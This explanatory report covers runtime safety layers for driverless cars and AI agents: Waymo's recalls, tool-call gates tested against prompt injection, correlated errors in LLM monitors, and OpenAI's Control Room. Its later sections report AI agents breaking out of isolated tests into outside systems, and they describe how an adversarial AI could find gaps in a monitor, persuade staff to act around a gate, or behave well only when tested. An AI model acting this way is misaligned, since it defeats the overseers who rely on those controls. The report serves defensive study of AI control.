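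Waymo's "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies each path before the car follows it. The model's decoder also produces signals for validating paths, and Waymo says the model's explicit list of objects makes validation possible. The check is therefore separate from path generation but seems to rely on the same learned perception, a weakness that Perception Simplex avoids with its own lidar program. Waymo does not say whether its layer has its own sensors or perception code, or what the car does when the layer rejects a path.

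Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA would run an end-to-end network, which goes from sensor data to a driving path without hand-written stages in between, alongside a conventional stack that adds redundancy and safety limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator lets the network drive when confidence is high that it can handle the situation, and otherwise returns to the conventional stack. This is a Simplex architecture in outline. Its value depends on the source of the confidence estimate. If the estimate comes from the network itself, the design has the indirect bypass that Wan and colleagues warn about, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

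Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, publishes the rule its cars check. Its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The minimum gap behind another car is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f).

Here *v* is the following car's speed and *v*_f is the speed of the car in front. The following car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than *b*_f. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

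If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *b*_f = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 40 metres. If the object in front is a wall, the last term disappears. With a half-second delay, the car that moves at 3 m/s and can speed up or brake at 1 m/s² then needs 7.75 metres, the same threshold calculated earlier.

Other rules cover gaps to the side, right of way and places with a blocked view. If every road user followed all the rules, no planned manoeuvre would cause a collision. A car that follows them can still be hit by one that doesn't, and how well the rules work depends on how accurately the car measures positions. Mobileye has therefore also designed two perception systems for its driverless cars, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each meant to be good enough to drive with on its own.

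| Company | What checks the driving | Separate code | Separate sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A layer that validates planned paths | For the validation, but it uses signals from the learned model | Not stated |
| Nvidia | An evaluator and a conventional driving stack | Yes, for the driving stack | Not stated |
| Mobileye | Formal rules and a second perception system | Yes | Yes, in the driverless design |

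Only Mobileye's design clearly has separate sensors as well as separate code, and its sensors can still fail at the same time because heavy rain or fog affects both cameras and lidar. Tesla is furthest from this pattern. Since 2024 it has relied mainly on an end-to-end network fed by cameras, and it has published little about any independent checker.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo has the longest driverless record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

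Waymo divides its own reported crashes by miles driven and compares the rate with one estimated from police records of human driving in the same areas. Matching the areas matters because city streets and rural roads have very different crash rates. The human rate is still an estimate, since people do not report every minor crash, and Waymo did the analysis itself. But even if the true human rate were only half the estimate, Waymo's cars would still have 64 per cent fewer injury crashes, rather than 82 per cent fewer.

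The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one road death per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about three over Waymo's distance, which is too few for a firm comparison. The miles also span many software versions, and a new release could be better or worse than the average.

The comparison also cannot isolate the validation layer's contribution, because it measures the whole service, including the learned driver, the choice of roads and remote staff. To measure that contribution, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer rejects a path and simulate what would have happened without it.

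### Closed lanes and no collisions

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in spring 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six cases in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the filing, the May events happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

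Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. With the update, the car was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it might be in one. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

In those last three incidents, cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Separately, a car appeared to try to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

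Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, five of its 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was the second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways. It is unclear whether the stated cause of the May events applies to the later ones.

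Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. A car in a closed lane could also satisfy a rule like Mobileye's minimum gap, because the lane may be empty for hundreds of metres. Driving there is dangerous because workers may step into the lane, trusting the cones to keep traffic out. A safety layer can enforce the closure only if its rules cover closed lanes and the car can recognise one.

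Other recalls involve similar duties. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but moved off before the buses had switched off their warning lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping. Better detection alone would not have fixed this, because the cars had already detected the water.

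### Safe moves that make a mission fail

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied a related gap in simulation. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel allowance. They inserted faults into the planner's commands that could, for example, make the car skip a checkpoint or waste fuel on a detour without bringing it near another vehicle.

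One monitor for a car simulates several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish its mission. It was compared with other methods over 108 runs each.

| Method | Missions completed | Runs with a mission fault detected | Runs that entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex layer for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
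| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Prediction of driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex layer made no difference because its designers had given it no information about the mission. It was adapted from the one in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, whose proof covers collisions but not routes. Checking the current mission state detected many faults, but usually too late to save the mission. As with the constraint set and the safe set, a state can violate no constraint yet already make a violation unavoidable, and here the violation is a missed checkpoint rather than a collision with a wall.

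The planner in these runs followed hand-written rules. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri used a network trained by reinforcement learning instead. It completed 28 per cent of missions by itself, 25 per cent with the Simplex layer and 75 per cent with the mission monitor. The monitor produced a large improvement in both tests, but the researchers had inserted the kinds of fault it checks for, and a real planner could fail in ways nobody had anticipated.

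The fallback was the weaker part. It had taken over in all 30 runs that still failed with the mission monitor in place, and 24 of those runs also broke a driving-safety limit. It could only slow down and follow its lane, which often wasn't enough in dense traffic. A fallback that could return to a missed checkpoint through heavy traffic would need much of the planner's ability, which would make it harder to verify.

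## Rules, gates and fallbacks for general-purpose AI agents

Engineers can give a car's mission monitor a list of checkpoints in advance, but a general-purpose AI agent may get a different mission with every request, and few of its possible failures involve a collision. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that, for example, read an inbox, run code or send money. A control program gives the model the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to use with it. The program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call. This is a control loop, so engineers can put a safety layer between the model and its tools.

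### What each part becomes

| Part | Car approaching a wall | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Files, accounts, what other people know and intend, and much else |
| Command | An acceleration between two limits | A tool call, which may contain a whole program or letter |
| Sensor data | A measurement that may be wrong | Text that may be wrong or may contain instructions |
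| Constraint set | Distance of at least zero | A few exact limits and many rules that depend on meaning |
| Model of the consequences | Two short equations | None that covers how people and other software will react |
| Fallback | Full braking | Refusing, pausing, undoing or handing over to a person |

The greatest loss is the model of an action's consequences. The car's monitor can calculate whether a command leaves enough room to stop, but no equation gives the consequences of an email. The recipient may ignore it, or act on it next week by changing a password. A program may run harmlessly until a certain date. So nobody can compute a safe set for the agent as a whole, and a monitor can usually check only the proposed call and the record of earlier calls.

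In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The injected text can give the agent a new goal, whereas a faulty distance sensor only gives a controller wrong information about its surroundings.

Commands are easier to handle because they have separate fields that an ordinary program can check, such as the recipient of an email. An agent that works by clicking on a screen loses this advantage. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen.

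### How a gate decides

A monitor for tool calls is often called a gate. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a triggering event, a set of conditions and an intervention. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who may be the user's son or a new colleague with the same name. The proposed transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a known family member, the gate asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan. AgentSpec allows any call that no rule covers.

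Progent has the opposite default. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gate that handles each call as follows:

1. It collects the rules for the tool named in the call.
2. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It then runs the call if the values satisfy an allowing rule.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the tool calls allowed before and after each change. Progent adopts the change automatically if it allows nothing new, and otherwise needs approval. An injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger would need a new permission, so the approver has a chance to refuse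 it.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also tracks where data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its method in *CaMeLoT*:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and other untrusted text and extracts values such as an address.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
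4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Because the planning model never reads outside text, hidden instructions cannot add a step to the plan, but they can still change a value, such as the address to which the plan sends a file. The tags are meant to catch such changes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that refusals can also leak private information if an attacker sees the contents of the refused request, but that seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

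The newest of these gates can also make one call depend on the results of earlier ones. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice from a supplier called Acme. The agent must first read the list of invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only the amount on the invoice. A simple list of permitted tools would have to allow payments of any amount to anyone.

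Engineers can also remove a connection altogether. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This blocks actions on outside websites without anyone having to judge each one.

### What the tests found

Researchers often test gates on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. The Toolathlon benchmark has longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

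| Gate and test | Harm without the gate | Harm with the gate | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79% of dangerous requests carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% | 59% completed without the gate, 54% with it |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | Little change |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | No figure | Almost no attacks succeeded | 84% completed without the gate, 77% with it |
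| Sapien, AgentDojo | 100%, by assumption | 5–7% of attacks possible | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks completed |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | 100%, by assumption | 15–38% of attacks possible | 45 of 80 runs completed without the gate, 43 with it |

The CaMeL figures come from later papers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports CaMeL's effect on attacks, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports its effect on tasks.

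Sapien faced a much harder test than Progent, so its remaining attacks do not show that it is worse. Shi and colleagues tested Progent by counting successful attacks on an agent that sometimes ignored them. For Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Wan and colleagues assume the same kind of worst-case controller in their separation theorem.

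AgentSpec's zero is a best case, since Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test. They also tested AgentSpec on an agent that wrote code. Outside two categories in which the agent never produced the requested flaw, the rules flagged 333 of 364 risky programs, though the researchers judged 58 of those flagged to be harmless on inspection. Rules written by a language model that had seen a tenth of the risky cases caught 87 per cent of the risky code in the rest.

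For Progent's main result, Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user, so the result does not depend on Progent's solver. The first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed those rules and every request for more permissions, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval, so the reviewer had little to do.

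The quality of a gate's checks matters as much as its design. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 ways of disguising a forbidden call, such as adding a second recipient or writing a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. A gate with simple checks would have allowed 18 of them, a more careful one 6, and one tied to the user's task only 1. They also tested this last gate with two small language models, which proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 per cent of attacks. The gate let through 1.3 and 7.7 per cent, though the attackers did not adapt to it.

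Gates can even make an agent more useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline booking system that would carry out changes the airline's policy forbade. With four gates that compared each change with the booking record, a small model's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A stronger model improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a smaller test. Nearly all of the small model's gain came from the gate for cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its interventions. Another gate was right only 5 per cent of the time, so engineers need to test each gate separately.

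The losses are larger when an agent works through a screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this case. The planner had to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen without seeing it, and a typical plan contained about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch the plan already allowed.

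More than four-fifths of the attacks that could get past Sapien depended on meaning. In one Toolathlon task, for example, the agent has to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation. The agent uses the right tool on the right file, but the summary is wrong. Progent can also miss an attack that tricks a shopping agent into preferring one product over another when the user would have allowed either.

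Gates also work less well when the agent has to take its instructions from outside. *ActGov* (2026) notes that some tasks require an agent to find legitimate targets in the same material that contains malicious instructions. If a user asks Sapien to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien reads the list before it writes the remaining rules, so anyone who can edit the list can add a permitted task.

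### A payment agent

Suppose an agent pays a small company's bills, and the owner sets a limit of $500 a day. Let *S* be the total paid so far today and *p* the proposed payment. The gate allows the payment if

*p* > 0 and *S* + *p* ≤ 500,

and otherwise refuses it. The only state that matters is *S*, and a refusal leaves *S* unchanged. Since *S* starts each day at zero, it can never exceed 500, whatever the agent proposes. This is the same argument that keeps the car in its safe set, and it still holds if the company replaces the language model.

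The gate must require *p* > 0, because otherwise a "payment" of −$400 would lower the recorded total and make room for more spending. It must also add each approved amount to *S* before it considers the next request. Otherwise, if two requests for $300 arrive together, the gate could compare both with a total of zero and allow $600. The agent must also have no way to pay except through the gate. An engineer can test or prove all of these properties with ordinary methods.

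Suppose the owner adds the rule "do not defraud anyone". The agent also sells used equipment, and it writes to a buyer that a machine passed its inspection in May. The message is ordinary salesmanship if the claim is true, but it may be fraud if the claim is false and the agent has seen the records. The text is the same in both cases, so for a gate that reads only the message, the distinguishability δ in Wan and colleagues' ambiguity theorem is zero. The gate's rates of missed fraud and needless refusal must therefore add up to at least 100 per cent.

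With access to the inspection records, the gate could check this claim. But another message might be fraudulent because the company does not intend to deliver, or because the agent is exploiting the buyer's misunderstanding, and no database reliably records these facts.

The owner can enforce narrower rules, such as paying only approved suppliers or requiring every payment to match an invoice. Each would prevent some frauds, but even together they would not cover everything the original rule does. The daily limit restricts what the company can lose through payments but does not limit what the buyer can lose by believing a false message. The owner could have another language model judge each message, but this learned monitor would make errors of its own.

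### Stopping an agent safely

The simplest fallback is to refuse a call and tell the agent why. This is often safe because files and bank balances usually stay as they are when the agent does nothing, whereas an aircraft keeps moving. The agent may then find an acceptable alternative. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84 per cent of Sapien's refusals within one further attempt. On AgentDojo, they followed only 31 per cent of refusals with a permitted call, mainly because the task often required the refused action.

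Refusing a command can do damage when the agent has finished only part of a job. If the agent has taken a shop's website offline to update it, and the gate refuses the command that brings it back, the site stays offline. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases may leave some in each.

A gate can avoid some of these cases by checking the whole plan before the first call. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to do this for an agent that helps a computer security team. One rule requires any incident ticket the agent opens to be closed eventually. Another requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. CaMeL alone might detect the missing approval only after a long investigation. But the check assumes that the plan will run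 to its end. An emergency stop after the agent opens a ticket would leave the ticket open.

The other fallbacks also have limits. Pausing suits an agent that is drafting a report, but not one that has taken a website offline. Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works for files with a saved copy but cannot unsend an email. It may also erase changes that other people have made since.

A person can take over from an agent, but needs time to understand what it was doing. People also make mistakes when an agent keeps asking for permission. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who caught 90 per cent of forbidden requests and never tired. With no gate in front of the reviewer, a hostile agent still got a severe action approved in 92.6 per cent of runs, because it could ask repeatedly. They recommend a fixed limit on requests, after which the system refuses automatically.

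Black-Box Simplex suggests a better approach for jobs that are dangerous to interrupt. It always keeps a checked escape plan, and an engineer could require the same of an agent. For example, before the agent takes a website offline, the gate would test and store a short script that brings the site back online. This would work only for jobs where someone can write such a script.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a fallback for a whole research organisation, a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's research models run and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to the news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, if they find a serious problem, send the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software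 that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay of up to 35 seconds, which arises because that software keeps temporary copies of earlier permissions.

An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in 35 seconds, and 1,000 such agents could make 7,000. The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice the problem, which ASTM's aircraft standard would require designers to include. Halting the model also doesn't by itself stop a program the agent has already started on another machine.

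If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests that depend on it. Reddy and colleagues' booking gates instead allow a call if the gate itself crashes. OpenAI's choice to refuse requests suits research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes computing time. It would be riskier for agents that keep a hospital's systems running, unless a simpler program could take over.

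### Foundation models inside Simplex-style systems

Safety rules are easier to find when an agent's actions are physical. Several proposals from 2026 therefore put foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) inside a system whose safety rules come from physics.

If a model proposes that a satellite fire its thrusters, a program based on orbital mechanics can calculate the new path and check that it stays at least a fixed distance from other satellites. *GURU*, which uses a rules engine as its monitor, divides authority this way. Language models turn people's requests into precise records with units and help people review the evidence, specialised learned models propose actions, and a validated physical model makes the final decision. The paper argues that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions at all.

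In tests of the system on computer simulations of air flowing around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share that settled on a solution rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 cases. In another test, a learned model combined with orbital physics predicted satellite collision risks better than four other methods, including specially trained language models. These results measure usefulness and accuracy, not how often the rules engine would catch a dangerous command. Parts of the proposed reactor control system are still research goals.

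*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* sets out a research programme, not a finished system. The lowest layer of its design is an ordinary Simplex architecture. Foundation models help turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships, and they draft safety rules for other tools to check, but they do not control the machine directly.

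The scene description is the weak point, because the monitor may apply a correct physical rule to an object the model has misidentified. The paper recommends that each learned part report "unknown" when the conditions it relies on no longer hold. The monitor could then slow the machine down instead of relying on a guess.

Physical rules can also be too narrow. One AgentSpec rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto any object not listed as safe to get wet. This protects a laptop, but the rule checks only where the liquid will go, so the robot could still pour bleach on a houseplant.

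## Whether a safety layer stays independent of a general-purpose AI

To stop the robot from pouring bleach on a houseplant, a monitor would need information about what bleach does to plants. It would need similar information to prevent every other harm that nobody has listed. Language models contain much of this information, so developers often use one language model to monitor another. The monitor is then a trained network much like the system it guards, rather than a simple, verified part.

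The case for putting general-purpose AI behind a safety layer rests on four premises:

1. The layer is much simpler than the AI, so engineers can verify the layer even though they cannot verify the AI.
2. The layer's rule captures the harm that people want to prevent.
3. The layer seldom fails on the same actions as the AI.
4. The AI cannot affect the world except through the layer.

The protective circuits on the Therac-20 came close to meeting all four. General-purpose AI puts each of them in doubt.

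### Simple rules and broad rules

The first two premises are in tension. An engineer can prove that the payment agent stays within its daily limit, but not that a language model will recognise every fraudulent message.

When a language model replaces a simple monitor, Littlewood and Rushby's bound for possibly perfect layers can't be used to show that the monitor lowers the risk of failure, because the model is known to make errors. An assessor then has to find out how often the AI and its monitor go wrong on the same action.

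Developers can require an action to pass both the fixed rules and the trained monitor. The rules' guarantee then still holds, and the monitor's errors matter only for harms the rules don't cover, which are most of the harms a general-purpose agent could cause.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Language models may fail together for the additional reason that their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods.

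Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used published answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another.

A monitor that can only allow or refuse has only one possible wrong answer for each item, so the independence of two models depends on whether they err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority view as the correct answer.

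In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of judge would make different mistakes. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, while an ordinary language model can reason before it answers. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 judgments for which they had human ratings. They then checked whether the language models repeated each decision model's most confident errors.

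| Source | What was counted | Result | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Both wrong and giving the same answer | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Both wrong and giving the same answer | 60% | 33% |
| Kohli | Items of 1,000 that all nine models got wrong | 51 | fewer than 1 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev | Confident errors that language models repeated | 96.0% | 50.3% |
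| Rao and Callison-Burch, Decider | Confident errors that language models repeated | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Some of these gaps probably overstate the problem. The expected leaderboard figures are based on the assumption that every wrong answer is equally attractive, but exam writers include tempting ones. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges may share a reading of the scoring rules that differs from the human raters', in which case some of their "errors" are disagreements about the rules. The Decider is also an adapted language model, so its design is less different than it sounds.

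Kohli's result is harder to explain away. In a simulation where judges found the same items difficult but otherwise voted independently, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. The real panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, about as often as its best single member (71.8 per cent).

Kohli also calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

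*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort helps little, because the result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. On two other sets of items, the nine models were worth 2.4 and 2.5 votes. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 by the same measure, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

The same correlation gives an idea of how much a second monitor would add. If two monitors each miss a proportion *p* of harmful actions, then

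P(both miss) = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose two monitors each miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25 per cent, but if their misses are correlated with a φ of 0.39, both miss 2.1 per cent. The second monitor then cuts the misses by a factor of 2.4 instead of 20. If each monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the second cuts the misses by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1,000 under independence. These figures are illustrative. The correlation for rare and dangerous actions could be higher or lower, because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, many of which people also disagreed about.

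### What a different maker changes

Kim and colleagues' data suggest that buying the monitor from another company reduces shared errors a little. In their regression on the larger leaderboard, the estimated rate of matching wrong answers is about 54 per cent for two models of average accuracy that share a maker and an architecture. For two that share neither, it is about 40 per cent, which is still three times the rate expected by chance.

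Higher accuracy has the opposite effect. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a maker added only 2 percentage points to the rate, but the rate rose from about 60 to 74 per cent when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure counts only the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

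κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If the two models agree on 91 per cent of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or one half. Goel and colleagues refined this older formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities a model gives to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

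They also had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 per cent. A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards the AI whose mistakes were most like its own.

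All of these experiments used questions with known answers or ratings, not agents taking harmful actions. They also show a correlation between capability and shared errors but don't establish its cause. Still, they make it unreasonable to assume that two language models' errors are statistically independent, whoever made the models. Giving the monitor different evidence is likely to reduce shared errors more than using a model from a different maker, just as lidar checks a camera better than a second camera does.

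### When the AI is more capable than its monitor

Developers often choose a small monitor because checking every action with a large model is slow and expensive. The only monitor as capable as the most capable model is a copy of that model, which shares its errors.

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when one model grades others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak monitor would likewise refuse good actions that it can't recognize as good, and people tend to switch off a safety layer that often refuses needlessly.

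Human checking can correct for a judge's bias. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human-checked examples needed by more than half. A company that would need 1,000 examples without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge.

A weak monitor can be adequate where checking an output is easier than producing it, as with the sorted list. Comparing a payment with an invoice takes little skill, even when the plan behind the payment is elaborate. A weak monitor is less suited to checking computer code, because an expert can write a subtle flaw in a minute that a reviewer may need days to find.

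Goel and colleagues offer some evidence that a smaller model can still help a larger one. They trained larger models on labels supplied by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the smaller models' 79.2 per cent. They gained most when the two models had made different mistakes. But each smaller model had first been trained for the task and was more accurate than the larger one at the start, so the experiment does not show that a less accurate monitor can keep a better model safe.

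A monitor that catches most of an AI's mistakes may still fail against an AI that tries to get past it. Suppose a monitor catches 98 of 100 kinds of harmful action and always misses the other two. If the AI's harmful actions are accidents spread evenly over all the kinds, 2 per cent get through. If the AI is trying to cause harm, it needs to find only one of the two gaps, and then every attempt that uses it gets through. Repeated attempts would help the AI find a gap, because it learns something about the monitor from each refusal. If the monitor is a similar model, the AI could also predict many of the monitor's decisions without making an attempt.

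### Ways around the layer

A robot's commands reach its motors through a few wires, so engineers can put a gate on all of them. A general-purpose agent also affects the world through the people who read its messages. If the gate blocks a payment, the agent might persuade an employee to make it, and that payment would not pass through the gate.

Even the technical barriers have failed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

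In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known methods of control would have prevented the OpenAI incident. They conclude that companies will do more good by spending additional money on controlling agents than on training them to have the right goals. But they do not regard control as a solved problem, and they expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough and change how they are run. On this view, developers have to work continually to keep the fourth premise true.

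If an AI can tell when people are testing it and behaves well only then, the test results will understate how often the safety layer has to step in afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. In March the evaluation organisation METR (2026) raised a similar concern about the alignment tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

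A model that behaves well only because a safety layer is checking its actions will go on behaving well while the checks continue, which is an advantage of keeping the layer always on. The model could still misbehave through actions the layer does not cover or when the layer is switched off, so a long record without interventions is not a reason to remove it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

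Researchers disagree about what kind of layer could satisfy the premises. David Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep the formal guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe a family of systems with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

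A shield in reinforcement learning has the same parts on a small scale. Like the shield's abstraction, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate those effects where feasible. It can leave out everything else, so a model for a chemical plant does not need to include the stock market.

This proposal has a good answer to the worry about capable systems, because a proof is usually easier to check than to find. A simple program could check a proof produced by a much more capable AI, whether or not that AI was trustworthy. However, the complexity moves into the world model and the specification, where a mistake can make a correct proof irrelevant. Engineers can write both for a reactor's temperature, but for the rule "do not defraud anyone" they would need a model of what buyers believe and a formal definition of deception.

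A developer could train the world model instead of writing it, but good predictions would not be enough to make an agent's decisions safe. Yu (2026), in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, notes that errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version that a program can analyse. It cites earlier work that measured the error such simplification introduces. If that error has a reliable bound, engineers can add the bound to their safety margin, as they do with a sensor's error. The combination is still a research aim and has not been shown to work for an agent on the open internet.

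### A guardrail without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail will be a trained model but want it to have no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without acting to bring them about. As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm each of an agent's proposed actions could cause, and the system would block or replace the action if the estimate crossed a threshold.

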